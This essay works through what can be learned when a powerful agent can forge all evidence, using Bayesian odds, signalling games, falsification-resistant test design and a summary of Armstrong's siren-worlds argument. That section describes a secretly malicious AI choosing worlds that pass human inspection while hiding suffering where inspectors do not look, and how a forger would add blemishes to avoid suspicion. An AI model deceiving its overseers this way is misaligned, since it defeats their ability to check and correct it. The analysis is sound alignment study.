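# Judging a Powerful Agent by Its Intentions When Its Results Cannot Be Checked

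## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

People usually judge a piece of work by inspecting it. A buyer drives a car before paying for it, and a regulator reads the trial results before licensing a drug. If the work passes, the maker's motives hardly matter. This way of judging depends on evidence that the maker does not control. Philosophers have long asked what happens when the maker is so powerful that it may have arranged everything an inspector could look at. The best-known example is Descartes's hypothesis of a God who deceives.

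Suppose a very powerful being gives a country a medicine and says it cures cancer without ill effects. Hospitals try it. Scans show the tumours shrinking, blood tests come back normal, and the patients say they feel well. But the doctors know that the being can alter scans, blood samples, and even what the patients feel and report, so it could have faked these results for a medicine that does nothing or for a slow poison. What have the doctors learned from the trial?

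This report examines the claim that when an agent can fabricate any evidence about what it has made, inspecting the thing gives no information about whether it is good, and a judge can base a verdict only on how far they already trusted the agent's intentions.

The *product* is whatever the agent makes or brings about that other people have to judge. Here it is a medicine, but it could also be a world, a plan, a message or a machine. The agent's *intention* is what it is trying to bring about, which may differ from what it achieves and from what it says. A *well-meaning agent* aims at the good of the people who receive the product, and an *ill-meaning agent* aims at something that harms them. *Mimicry* is when an ill-meaning agent produces the same evidence that a well-meaning one would. The claim, as stated, applies only when the agent can fabricate *any* evidence. It would not apply to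 the doctors if they had even one source of evidence about the being that it could neither alter nor stage (an *outside channel*).

### The argument about an all-powerful being

One blunt version of the claim comes from an online forum discussion about belief in God. A sceptic imagined becoming convinced that an all-powerful being existed. Such a being could effortlessly appear to be anything it wanted, whatever it was really like, and could support the appearance with perfectly persuasive evidence on any scale. The evidence would make the sceptic much more confident that the being was very powerful. It would also make the sceptic more confident that the being was *all*-powerful, though the sceptic doubted whether anyone could tell an all-powerful being from a very powerful one. The sceptic would remain entirely agnostic about whether the being was honest.

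A great display of power helps to tell strong beings from feeble ones, because a feeble being is unlikely to manage it. But it should not change our estimate of a being's honesty, because an honest being and a dishonest one can manage it equally well if both are strong.

Another participant in a related discussion made a milder point that people could mistake for this one. The participant argued that if Australia disappeared tomorrow, we would be justified in believing in some very powerful thing or things, perhaps beings and perhaps not. We still wouldn't know whether they were honest, loving or patient, and each of those qualities would need its own proof. This point is about how much a believer has to prove, and it leaves open that someone might one day supply the missing proofs, whereas the argument about the all-powerful being is that nobody could.

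"Agnostic" here means leaving one's opinion of the being's honesty unchanged by the display. The argument does not support putting the chance of honesty at one half, or at any other particular figure. If the evidence is worthless, someone who thought the being 90% likely to be honest before the display should still think so afterwards, someone who thought it 10% likely should stay at 10%, and seeing more miracles of the same kind should not bring them closer to agreement.

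Honesty is also narrower than good intention. A being that means well might tell a comforting lie, and a malicious one might do harm by telling the truth at a bad moment. The doctors care about honesty because they want to know whether the medicine is what the being says it is, but they most need to know whether the being means them well.

A commenter on the forum objected that the sceptic had not defined "all-powerful", even as "powerful enough to do such-and-such". The objection is fair, and answering it makes the argument stronger, because the argument needs very little of omnipotence. A being that could only control what the doctors are able to check about this one medicine would leave them just as badly off in judging it. The commenter also asked why the sceptic had singled out honesty, since there can be no evidence for *any* trait of an entity that can change a person's perceptions,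 memory and mental processes. The reply did not dispute the philosophy, but defended honesty as the more effective thing to raise with religious believers, presumably because a believer who relies on a revelation relies on the honesty of whoever sent it.

If the commenter is right, the point covers intentions too, since what an agent aims at is one of its traits. The being that can forge a blood test can also forge every sign of kindness, so the doctors can't check its motives any better than its medicine. For them, judging the agent by its intentions can only mean relying on the opinion of its motives they held before the medicine arrived, rather than examining its motives instead of its results.

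The commenter's version is broader than it needs to be. Taken literally, it would also cover the being's power, and there it looks wrong, because an entity that can rewrite someone's memory has a great deal of power. It also treats two abilities as one, staging the world and editing the doctors' minds, when the claim about the medicine requires only the first. Doctors who are shown false samples can still think clearly about the possibility that the samples are false. If the agent edits their minds, they lose that ability, along with their grounds for believing that they are dealing with a powerful being at all.

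### Outcomes that are missing, late or forged

People say of very different outcomes that nobody can check them, and the claim is about only some of these.

Some outcomes can never be observed. Suppose the being adds that its medicine secures a happy life after death, from which no news ever returns. No scan bears on this, so the doctors have no evidence to weigh, genuine or otherwise. Steve Zara, an atheist writer whom a commenter quotes under Victor Reppert's blog post *Debunking the Defeasibility Test* (2012), makes a similar complaint about God. He lists attributes that believers ascribe to God, including unlimited power and perfect goodness, holds that no test against reality could ever show any of them to be true, and asks how anyone would measure perfect goodness. Zara's objection is that we have no way to measure these attributes, whereas the forum sceptic imagines having as much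 apparent evidence of goodness as anyone could wish for and being unable to use it. They also disagree about power, since the sceptic thinks a display could support a claim to it and Zara considers it as untestable as the other attributes.

Other outcomes become observable only later. If the medicine makes the patients' children sterile, the doctors will find out from thirty years of careful records. They know where the evidence will come from and can plan for not having it yet, for instance by treating a few patients and making the rest wait. This takes time, and some of those who wait may die. If the doctors treat everyone at once, the harm may be irreversible by the time they find it.

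When evidence is forged, the outcome itself may be close at hand. The patients either have tumours or do not, and a genuine scan would show which today. The doctors have thousands of scans that look genuine, but the being arranged them. Ordering another thousand would not help, because the being can arrange those just as easily.

The distinction matters because what helps in one situation can be useless in another. Waiting helps when an outcome is late, but not when the evidence is forged. An outside source of information would expose a forgery, but it would reveal nothing about an afterlife unless it reached that far. One situation can also turn into another. If the being still controls the hospital records in thirty years, it can hide the sterility that honest records would have revealed, and the doctors will have gained nothing by waiting. The claim is most troubling when the agent's control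 over the evidence lasts.

### Whether anyone can tell, and whether intentions make it good

"Judging by intentions" is ambiguous in a second way. It can mean that the being's intentions are the best available evidence of whether the medicine works, which is a claim about knowledge. It can also be a moral claim that a medicine given out of kindness is a good gift for that reason, whatever it does to the people who take it.

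A person's intentions can be good when the results are bad, or the reverse. A nurse gives a patient a vaccine in good faith, and the batch turns out to be contaminated. A man slips his uncle what he thinks is poison, and it happens to cure the uncle's infection. Even if a full inquiry established all the facts in both cases, including the motives and the effects, people could still have a purely moral disagreement about how much the motives should count.

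With the being's medicine it is the other way round. Let the doctors all agree that nothing counts except the effect on patients. They still do not know the effect. Intentions matter to these doctors only as a clue: a well-meaning being with that much power would probably hand over a medicine that works, and an ill-meaning one probably would not. (The clue is only as good as the assumption that the being achieves what it aims at. Great power makes this likelier without guaranteeing it, since a being could be strong and kind and still mistaken about what is good for people.)

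So a person can believe that only results matter morally and still accept that, when someone has forged the results, we can rely only on trust in the maker. Someone who believes that the motive makes a gift good faces the same difficulty, because the motive is hidden too. The claim stated at the start is about what we can know, and it takes no side on the moral question. Even if we can judge only by intentions, it doesn't follow that good intentions make the product good.

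### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule helps define worthless evidence precisely. It describes how a piece of evidence should change the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis. The rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds, which are one probability divided by another. If a hypothesis has a 75% chance of being true and its only rival has a 25% chance, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis.

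A woman is buying a used car from a stranger. She thinks there is a 75% chance that he is honest about its condition and a 25% chance that he is hiding a fault, which gives odds of 3 to 1 that he is honest. She asks if her own mechanic can inspect the car, and he agrees. Suppose that 90% of honest sellers would agree, as would 30% of sellers hiding a fault, because some of them would gamble that the mechanic will miss it. His agreement is then three times as likely if he is honest as if he is hiding a fault. Her odds triple to 9 to 1, so her confidence that he is honest rises from 75% to 90%.

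Now he produces a service book with a stamp for every year. Suppose that 80% of honest sellers can show one. If dishonest sellers couldn't get the stamps, the book would be strong evidence that he is honest. But suppose that anyone can buy the stamps, and that 80% of dishonest sellers have done so. The book is then equally likely whether he is honest or not, so she multiplies her odds by one and they stay at 9 to 1. She was right to expect an honest seller to have the book, but it isn't evidence of his honesty because she should have expected it just as much from a dishonest one.

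In symbols, let *W* be the hypothesis that the agent is well-meaning, *I* the hypothesis that it is ill-meaning, and *E* the evidence. The expression P(*E* | *W*) stands for the probability of the evidence if the agent is well-meaning. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid I)}$$

The left side gives the odds after the evidence. The first fraction on the right gives the odds before it, which come from *prior trust*, the probability the judge assigns to the agent being well-meaning before looking at the evidence. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the agent is well-meaning divided by its probability if the agent is ill-meaning. A ratio above 1 raises trust and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A third hypothesis is that the agent does not care about people either way, and the same formula compares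 it with either of the others.

In these terms, the claim about the medicine is that the likelihood ratio equals 1 for everything the doctors can observe, so their trust is the same after the trial as before it. The power to fabricate may not be enough to make the ratio exactly 1, because an agent that could mimic a well-meaning one might not choose to.

The formula also helps with an exchange on the forum about certainty. One participant pointed out that evidence can in principle raise a person's confidence to 100% if it is sure to occur on one hypothesis and could not occur on any other, because the bottom of the likelihood ratio is then zero. Another asked what observation could qualify, since a still higher god might be the cause of anything people observe. A person can also start at 100%, in which case the odds are infinite and multiplying them by any ordinary ratio leaves them infinite.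 Evidence can therefore fail to change someone's confidence for two unrelated reasons: the person was already certain, or the evidence was equally probable under either hypothesis.

Reppert's post was prompted by Peter Boghossian's refusal to debate David Marshall, a Christian, because Marshall had not adequately answered the question "What would it take for you to lose your faith?" The philosopher Matt McCormick calls this demand the defeasibility test (a belief is defeasible if some consideration could overturn it). On this view, talking to a believer who fails the test is useless. Reppert objects that a reasonable person can have grounds for belief, such as a direct experience of God, that are not open to public debate, and that people are poor at predicting what would change their minds.

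The likelihood ratio suggests another objection. Imagine someone who gives even odds that an all-powerful being is honest, and who would welcome a better estimate. If every miracle is as probable from a liar as from an honest being, this person should say that no miracle would settle the question, but a dogmatist would say the same. To tell the two people apart, one would have to offer them evidence from an outside source and see which of them took it into account.

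## How does the argument get from fabricated evidence to trust alone?

Let *E* be a clean trial of the medicine, one with no sign of failure or harm. A well-meaning being would produce a clean trial with probability *g*, and an ill-meaning being would produce one with probability *f*. The likelihood ratio is then *g*/*f*. If the doctors' prior trust is *T*, and we leave out beings that do not care about people either way, Bayes' rule gives their trust after the trial:

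$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{T g}{T g + (1-T) f}$$

Perfect mimicry means that *f* equals *g*. The two cancel, the denominator becomes 1, and the doctors' trust stays at *T*. This holds for any value of *g*, so it makes no difference how impressive the trial is.

Suppose the doctors' trust starts at 70%, and *g* is 0.95 because a bad batch or a mislabelled sample could spoil the trial of even a real cure. If an ill-meaning being could seldom manage a clean trial, say with *f* at 0.05, a clean trial would raise the doctors' trust to about 98%. With *f* at 0.5, their trust would rise to about 82%, and with *f* at 0.95 it would stay at exactly 70%.

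### Doubt about the power

These figures assume that the doctors know what an ill-meaning being could do, but more likely they would be unsure. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the being can mimic perfectly, and that otherwise an ill-meaning being would get a clean trial 5% of the time. Then *f* is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.14, and their trust rises to about 94%. If they put the chance of perfect mimicry at 90%, *f* is 0.86 and their trust rises only to about 72%.

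| Chance that the being can mimic perfectly | *f* | Likelihood ratio | Trust after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 19 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 6.8 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.9 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.86 | 1.1 | 72% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 1 | 70% |

The conclusion therefore weakens gradually as perfect mimicry becomes less likely. Someone who thinks it likely but not certain should still learn a little from the trial, and someone who thinks it unlikely should learn a lot. But a small chance of mimicry matters more than the last column suggests. A 10% chance lowers the doctors' trust by only four points, but it raises the probability that they are dealing with a poisoner from about 2% to about 6%.

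The possibility of mimicry also limits what further trials can do. Each new clean trial makes it less likely that the being is ill-meaning if the being cannot mimic, but is as worthless as the first if it can. With a 10% chance of perfect mimicry, a second clean trial raises the doctors' confidence that the being means well to nearly 96%, and further trials cannot raise it past that. With a 90% chance, their confidence can never get much above 72%.

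### Why a display can prove power and leave honesty open

Suppose the being lifts a mountain into the air in front of the whole country. Beforehand, the doctors gave a 1% chance that it was strong enough to do this. They think a strong being would put on such a show with probability 0.9, and a weak one could fake it convincingly with probability 0.0001. The show is 9,000 times as likely from a strong being, so the doctors should now be about 99% sure that it is strong. But their trust in its honesty stays at 70%, as the forum sceptic argued, because an honest being is no more likely to put on the show than a dishonest one.

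That calculation assumes that the doctors saw no connection between power and goodwill. If they had already believed that 90% of strong beings mean well, then becoming sure that this being was strong would raise their trust to about 90%. The display would have changed their trust, but only because of a prior opinion about strong beings that the display did nothing to confirm.

A display of power can also cancel earlier evidence. The doctors who reached 94% after the trial did so because they saw only a 10% chance of perfect mimicry. If the being then shows them that it can forge any scan, the clean trial is no longer evidence, and they have to go back to 70%.

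A display of ability establishes a minimum. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the economic theory of communication between people who know different things, gives the example of a pianist. By playing well, she can show that she has at least a certain skill. She can't show that she has no more than that, because a listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Likewise, to rely on the scans, the doctors have to know that the being is too weak to forge them, but a being that could forge them might hide that ability. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* similarly describes obstacles to being very confident of any upper limit on the power of advanced artificial agents. A low estimate of the chance of mimicry is therefore harder to justify than a high estimate of the being's strength.

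### The premises

The result that trust stays exactly where it was depends on five premises.

1. *Motive.* An ill-meaning agent wants to pass for a well-meaning one. Some might prefer to terrorise people, or might not bother to pretend. If only half of them would mimic, and the rest would produce a clean trial 5% of the time, *f* is 0.5 and trust rises to 82%, even if every one of them has the power.

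2. *Ability.* The agent can produce whatever evidence a well-meaning agent would produce. Economists also study the opposite case. As Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, explain, the usual model of evidence assumes that what a person can show depends on what they are like. Showing something that only certain people could show then proves that one is among them. For an ill-meaning agent *f* would be zero.

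3. *No cost.* Faking costs the agent nothing, or too little to affect what it does.

4. *No outside channel.* The doctors have no evidence except what the agent could have staged. A source beyond its reach would have a likelihood ratio of its own, and they could multiply their odds by it.

5. *Knowledge.* The doctors know that the other four premises hold.

The last premise is easy to overlook. Suppose 1,000 such beings each offer a medicine, of whom 700 mean well and 300 are ill-meaning but mimic the others perfectly. Clean trials follow for 665 of the well-meaning beings and 285 of the ill-meaning ones. After each clean trial, doctors who know about the mimicry will be 70% confident, while doctors who wrongly believe that *f* is 0.05 will be 98% confident. Both groups will be right 70% of the time.

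The argument is therefore about what the evidence supports, which may well differ from what people believe. Kartik et al. (2007) define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They point out that traditional equilibrium analysis has no room for such beliefs, because it assumes that listeners correctly anticipate how speakers behave. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people responded to the same message with very different degrees of strategic sophistication. An ill-meaning being would do best with less sophisticated people, which gives it a reason to hide how much it can fake.

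### Why both kinds of agent would send the same message

So far *f* has been a number that the doctors must estimate. Signalling theory lets us derive it from what the agent wants. In a signalling game, a *sender* knows something that a *receiver* does not, which economists call the sender's type. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver responds to it. The two are in *equilibrium* when neither could do better by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays the same. In a *pooling equilibrium*, every type sends the same signal with certainty, so the receiver learns nothing from it. In a *separating equilibrium*, each type sends a different signal, which tells the receiver the sender's type.

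The beings with *f* and *g* both at 0.95 do not quite fit the definition of pooling, because each has a 5% chance of producing something other than a clean trial. Sobel also notes that if all types choose at random among several signals with the same probabilities, the receiver still learns nothing beyond the prior.

Pooling can sustain itself. In the best-known model, by the economist Michael Spence, workers know how able they are, but employers see only their education. Suppose every employer assumes that applicants without a degree are the least able. If a degree is easy enough to get that even the least able workers would rather get one than go without, everybody gets a degree, and employers learn nothing about ability from it. But the same labour market can also have a separating equilibrium, if able workers find study easier and get so much education that the others don't try to match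 them. So a common interest in looking good isn't enough to establish that everyone will look the same, because that also depends on how hard it is for each of them to look good.

Economists call a signal *cheap talk* when sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off. Sobel gives a short argument about such signals that is close to the sceptic's. Suppose every type of sender has the same favourite response from the receiver. If one message led to that response and another led to a worse one, every type would send the first, so in equilibrium the receiver responds the same way whatever the sender is like. Both beings want the doctors to accept the medicine, the well-meaning one because it works and the ill-meaning one because it is poison. If producing evidence is as easy for the being as talking, the doctors cannot use evidence to tell the two apart.

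Cheap talk can be informative when the parties' interests overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who wants the receiver's action to depend on the truth but also wants it to be a little higher than the receiver does. Suppose a city engineer knows what a bridge should cost, and the council thinks every figure from 0 to 100 million dollars is equally likely. The council wants to spend the right amount, and the engineer wants to spend 10 million more than that. If the council believed her exact figures, she would add 10 million to each, so it cannot take them at face value.

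It can believe something vaguer. Let her say "small" when the right figure is below 30 million and "large" when it is above. On hearing "small" the council spends 15 million, the middle of that range, and on hearing "large" it spends 65 million. If the right figure is exactly 30 million, the engineer would like 40 million, which is 25 million away from either response, so she has no reason to prefer one word to the other. Below 30 million she prefers to say "small", because 65 million would be too much even for her. With this bias two words are the most that can work, and if she wanted an extra 25 million or more, nothing she said would be informative. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum* to the paper, found incorrect statements in the proof that equilibria of this form exist. They repaired the proof, and the theorem stands.)

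The council can learn from the engineer because she would regret some exaggerations. The poisoner always wants the doctors to accept, so it would not regret any exaggeration.

Cheap talk always has a *babbling equilibrium*, even when the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. In this equilibrium, the receiver ignores what the sender says, so the sender has no reason to match its words to the truth. Doctors who have decided to ignore everything the well-meaning being says may therefore go on ignoring it, and the being may have no way to talk them out of it.

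### What happens when faking has a price

Forgery usually has a cost for the forger. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) lists the risk of punishment after an audit, the time a manager spends falsifying accounts, and people's own dislike of lying. Its model adds a cost of misreporting for the sender to the cheap-talk model. This cost grows at an increasing rate with the size of the lie and is multiplied by a number *k*. When *k* = 0, the model is cheap talk again.

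In the equilibria that Kartik studies, nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and marks the claims down. The receiver would mark down a true claim too, and so would think an honest sender worse than it was. Senders near the bottom of the scale exaggerate by different amounts, so the receiver can work out what they are like. Those near the top cannot go beyond the highest claims, so they end up making the same ones. The reports come close to the truth as *k* grows. As *k* shrinks towards zero, more senders make the highest claims, and their claims become extremely inflated.

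The crowding depends on a highest possible claim. When claims can rise without limit, Kartik et al. show that any disincentive to lie, however small, allows an equilibrium in which the receiver learns everything. The medicine trial does have a highest claim, since no result is better than every patient recovering with no side effects. A genuine cure might come close to that result, and a forger can claim it too. So a small disincentive to forge would probably not be enough to protect the doctors from forged results.

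They might do better with a better-designed test. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a regulator should design a test when the agent can secretly alter what goes into it. Their example is car makers who fitted *defeat devices*, software that cut a vehicle's emissions only during tests. The regulator wants to approve only cars that meet the standard, while the maker wants its cars approved whether or not they meet it.

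They prove that when faking costs the maker nothing, the only equilibrium outcome is uninformative. The regulator approves every car if the average car is worth approving and rejects every car if it is not, as it would without a test. This is the medicine argument in a different setting, but here the worthlessness of the maker's evidence follows from what the maker wants and what faking costs, so the argument does not need to assume it.

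The regulator can recover some information if faking costs the maker something. Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate this with cars whose true scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, where 0 is the legal standard. Approval is worth 1 to the maker, and raising a car's apparent score by *d* points costs γ × *d*/(1 + *d*), where γ (gamma) sets how expensive faking is.

At γ = 2 the regulator can sort the cars perfectly by requiring a score of 1. For a car that truly scores 0, faking a 1 costs exactly what approval is worth. It costs more for a dirtier car, so the maker does not try. Makers of cars that truly score between 0 and 1 do fake a 1, but the regulator doesn't mind because those cars are legal.

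At γ = 1, the test can no longer sort cars perfectly. If a top score guaranteed approval, makers of very dirty cars would pay to fake one, so the best test approves even legal cars only 80% of the time. It also gives a car at −1 a 5% chance of approval, because with no chance its maker would have more reason to cheat. At γ = 0.1, on the same formulas, these figures fall to 8% and 0.5%. An approval is still 16 times as likely for a legal car as for the car at −1, but the regulator now rejects more than nine legal cars in ten. As the price of faking falls towards zero, approvals become rarer until the regulator has nothing left to learn from.

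The results of both models depend on how much money or effort faking takes compared with what the faker stands to gain. Forging a regulator's records may be expensive for a car maker but effortless for the being the forum sceptic imagined. Even a very small effort might deter a being that had very little to gain. But as the effort required goes to zero, according to Perez-Richet and Skreta, a regulator can get useful information only if it has a way to detect the faking itself. The doctors would need a detector that the being could not also control.

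### From the agent to the product

The car makers' intentions do not come into this at all. Makers of clean and dirty cars want the same thing, and when the test becomes worthless the regulator falls back on its prior opinion of the *cars*. So a judge who cannot use the evidence has to fall back on some prior opinion, but it need not be an opinion of the maker's intentions. To get from trust in the being to a verdict on its medicine, the doctors need another formula:

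$$P(\text{product good}) = P(W) \times a + P(I) \times b$$

Here *a* is the chance that the medicine is good if the being is well-meaning, and *b* is the same chance if the being is ill-meaning, both given everything the doctors have seen. P(*W*) and P(*I*) are also the doctors' probabilities after the trial.

Suppose mimicry has left two doctors at 70% trust, and both put *b* at 0.1. The first thinks a kind and powerful being would nearly always get a medicine right, and puts *a* at 0.9. Her probability that the medicine is good is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The second thinks that such a being could easily misunderstand human bodies, and puts *a* at 0.5. His probability is 38%. They trust the being's intentions equally and have seen the same trial, yet she might prescribe the medicine and he probably would not. The word "only" in the original claim is already too strong, unless something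 fixes *a* and *b* for everyone. (What determines *a* is a question of its own.)

How much trust matters depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. An ill-meaning but patient being might hand over a real cure now so that people will accept something worse from it later. Then *b* could be nearly as high as *a*, and the being's intentions would make little difference to whether *this* medicine is safe.

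The trial can also change *a* without changing trust. Suppose a well-meaning being succeeds in making a cure only 60% of the time and lets the hospitals record what really happens, so the trial is clean exactly when the cure works. Suppose an ill-meaning being always sends poison and forges a clean trial 60% of the time. A clean trial is then equally likely from either, so trust stays at 70%. Before the trial, the chance that the medicine was good was 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. After a clean trial, the doctors know that if the being means well, its cure works, so *a* rises from 0.6 to 1 and the chance that the medicine is good rises to 70%.

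Mimicry alone doesn't establish that inspecting the product gives no information about whether it is good. That conclusion follows if a well-meaning being is certain to succeed, because the trial then cannot raise *a* any further. It also follows if a well-meaning being stages its evidence too, perhaps to spare the patients worry, because a clean trial then looks the same whether or not the cure worked. Otherwise inspection can still help the doctors, but their trust in the being limits how much. If an ill-meaning being's medicine is always bad, doctors who are 70% confident that the being means well can never become more than 70% confident that its medicine is good, however clean the trials are.

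## Can a product that looks good be a reason for suspicion?

Perfect mimicry leaves the doctors' trust unchanged, but a clean trial can lower it if an ill-meaning being is more likely to produce one than a well-meaning being is. Suppose a well-meaning being doesn't interfere with the trial, and ordinary mishaps mean that even a real cure gives a clean trial only 60% of the time (*g* = 0.6). An ill-meaning being works harder at appearances and gets a clean trial for its poison 95% of the time (*f* = 0.95). Doctors who began at 70% trust should then fall to about 60% after a clean trial.

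With the same figures, a trial with a few blemishes should raise the doctors' trust to about 95%, because a well-meaning being produces one 40% of the time and an ill-meaning being only 5%. If one result lowers their trust, the other must raise it, because the average of their trust after each result, weighted by how likely they think that result is, must equal the 70% they started with. So if they would become more suspicious whatever the trial showed, they should have been more suspicious before it began.

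An ill-meaning being that understood this would add blemishes. If it spoiled 40% of its trials, *f* would fall to 0.6 and the doctors would again learn nothing. Distrusting a perfect result therefore works only against a forger who doesn't expect it, or who has to make the product look as good as possible because several products compete and the judge takes whichever looks best.

### Worlds built to pass inspection

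Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) is about a choice of this kind. Armstrong imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and secretly malicious. Its makers allow it only to design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about, and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan makes it real exactly as designed. The AI does all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

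The inspectors judge each world by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria. These include their values, the ways they would explore the world, the statistics they would collect, and any clever plans for finding out what was really going on. The criteria are much simpler than a whole future universe, so they leave much of any world unchecked. The AI looks for a design that passes every check and puts as much suffering as it can into the unchecked parts. Armstrong calls the result a *siren world*. He says the AI would fail only if the criteria were perfect and included a full account of what is valuable. But people with such criteria would already have solved the problem of getting an AI to aim at the right things.

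A siren world built to fool an inspector who distrusts worlds that look too perfect would look flawed at first. Armstrong thinks the one that would fool him would look complicated and wrong, with a hint of something worth investigating. As he investigated, it would seem to confirm ideas about a good life that he had never managed to put into words, and it would settle each doubt he raised.

The AI in this story forges nothing. The inspectors have the true design, and a capable enough inspector could find the suffering in it. The being with the medicine had to control the scans, but this AI only has to know where the inspectors will not look, which takes much less power.

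### Why a real utopia would seldom win

Armstrong then argues that a siren world doesn't need a designer. If a malicious AI could design one, it is among the possible futures, so a blind search through all of them that kept whichever scored highest on the criteria would eventually come across it.

The search could also return what Armstrong calls a *marketing world*, the world that impresses the inspectors most, by whatever means. Nobody has hidden any evil in it, but it may be terrible in every other respect because the search ranked it only by its effect on the inspectors. A real utopia would seldom rank higher, because its people would be getting on with their lives instead of constantly showing observers how happy they are.

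In the discussion below the essay, Armstrong describes this as a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after a population of happy people and leaves them alone. The other has puppets that no outside observer can tell from people, and it can make them do or appear to feel anything. An observer scores both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know. The one with puppets can have them do whatever scores best, but the other would have to start compelling its people to match that score.

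Armstrong connects this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Adding more checks does not solve the problem. If the inspectors use a summary statistic, then an automated test, and then look briefly themselves, the search will find whatever passes the statistic and the test and also impresses the inspectors.

One commenter asked how anybody could search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that we might instead ask an AI to simulate the results of its own plan. We could then glance at them and approve or reject the plan. We wouldn't have to search ourselves, but we would be in the same position as the inspectors in the original story.

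### Do good things come together?

A commenter doubted that marketing worlds would appear without a malicious designer, because the things people value tend to occur together. The commenter argued that a world chosen for its low abortion rate would probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong replied that the world with the *lowest* abortion rate would be one where nobody conceives, or where there are no people. Many worlds may have plenty of both apples and bananas, but the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

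As an example, the commenter then said that if you ask for a fast, efficient and durable car but forget to mention aerodynamics, you still won't get one shaped like a brick, because a brick-shaped car that performed as well would be harder to build. Someone replied that you might get one if the designer removed the air first, since there would then be no drag.

The car example also suggests that faking is harder than producing the real thing. Armstrong had raised a version of this objection himself, arguing that siren worlds should be rarer than utopias because they have to contain both the suffering and the machinery that hides it. He answers that they are indeed rare, but they are dangerous because they score so high, and a search for the highest score will pick out even a very rare world. Whether faking is harder also depends on what the inspector measures. A bridge that only seems able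 to carry a loaded lorry is probably harder to build than one that can carry it, but wiring people's mouths into a smile is easier than making them happy.

Another commenter accepted that the best-looking world would probably not be the best one, but asked why it should be worse than a world picked at random from those that look acceptable. The criteria are our best guide to quality, so the world that does best on them still seems the best choice. Armstrong answered that making a world look good takes effort away from making it good.

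I think the disagreement turns on how wrong the inspectors can be.

Picking the best-looking product is sensible when inspection errors are small, but dangerous if even a few products can cause enormous errors. Suppose 1,000 worlds look acceptable, their true values are spread evenly from 50 to 100, and the inspectors never misjudge one by more than 5 points. The world with the top score must then be worth at least 90, while a random choice is worth 75 on average. But if we add one disastrous world, whose true value is −1,000 but which the inspectors would score at 110, choosing the top score guarantees picking it, while a random choice has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of doing so.

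Another suggestion in the thread was to measure the problem by giving the search only half of the inspectors' criteria and checking how often the winning worlds met the other half. This would show whether worlds that satisfy some of the values people can write down tend to satisfy the rest, though the values nobody has managed to write down might behave differently. The test would not work against a malicious designer that knew about the hidden half, because the designer could satisfy both halves.

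### Settling for good enough

Armstrong's main remedy is to stop looking for the best world. The inspectors decide what would count as a good world, then choose at random among the worlds that qualify or take the first one they find. Siren and marketing worlds qualify too, but merely acceptable worlds far outnumber them.

A smaller search also helps. Armstrong supposes that one world in 10<sup>100</sup> is acceptable and one in 10<sup>120</sup> is a siren or marketing world. If the inspectors look at 10<sup>102</sup> random worlds, they can expect about 100 acceptable ones, and the chance of seeing even one siren or marketing world is about one in 10<sup>18</sup>. They could then safely choose the best world they saw. But the method's safety depends on these proportions, which Armstrong invented for illustration.

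He also suggests limiting the options to what people could realistically do. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as which stocks to buy or which charities to support, give 2<sup>25</sup> possible futures, or about 33 million. A set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, and because the decisions matter, some of the futures are likely to be good. Armstrong adds that this works only if none of the decisions switches on an AI that is trying to score well on the inspectors' criteria.

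That proviso may be hard to meet. One commenter imagined that one of the 25 decisions is whether to buy shares in a small company, which uses the money to build a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine will exist only if the inspectors choose its future, so it has a reason to make that future attractive to them. One of the options therefore contains a designer, even though nobody put one into the search.

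Another reply is that people who try to build a benevolent AI are more likely to get it slightly wrong than exactly right, and the worlds designed by these nearly benevolent AIs may look as good as siren worlds. Bad worlds that pass inspection would then be common. If there were nine of them for every good one, choosing at random among the worlds that pass would pick a bad one 90% of the time.

Armstrong concedes that settling for good enough doesn't help when the malicious AI chooses which worlds to show, and may even make things worse. It suits a search in which nobody has arranged the options. In the doctors' case, the being chose the medicine and could have made sure it was merely good enough. Years later, a commenter asked Armstrong whether the lesson was to model our uncertainty carefully rather than to avoid optimising. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising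 might still be useful.

### Too many witnesses

Evidence can be too good even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies tests that have a small chance of being broken without anyone noticing. Its main example is the police identity parade, where a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people.

They take their error rates from an experiment in which volunteers watched a staged crime. When the culprit was in the line, 48% of the volunteers failed to pick him out. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway, and dividing by the six people in the line gives an innocent suspect a 13.3% chance of being chosen. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that a few parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that in those parades each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not.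 With even odds of guilt beforehand, their formula gives these chances of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all agreeing | No parades biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
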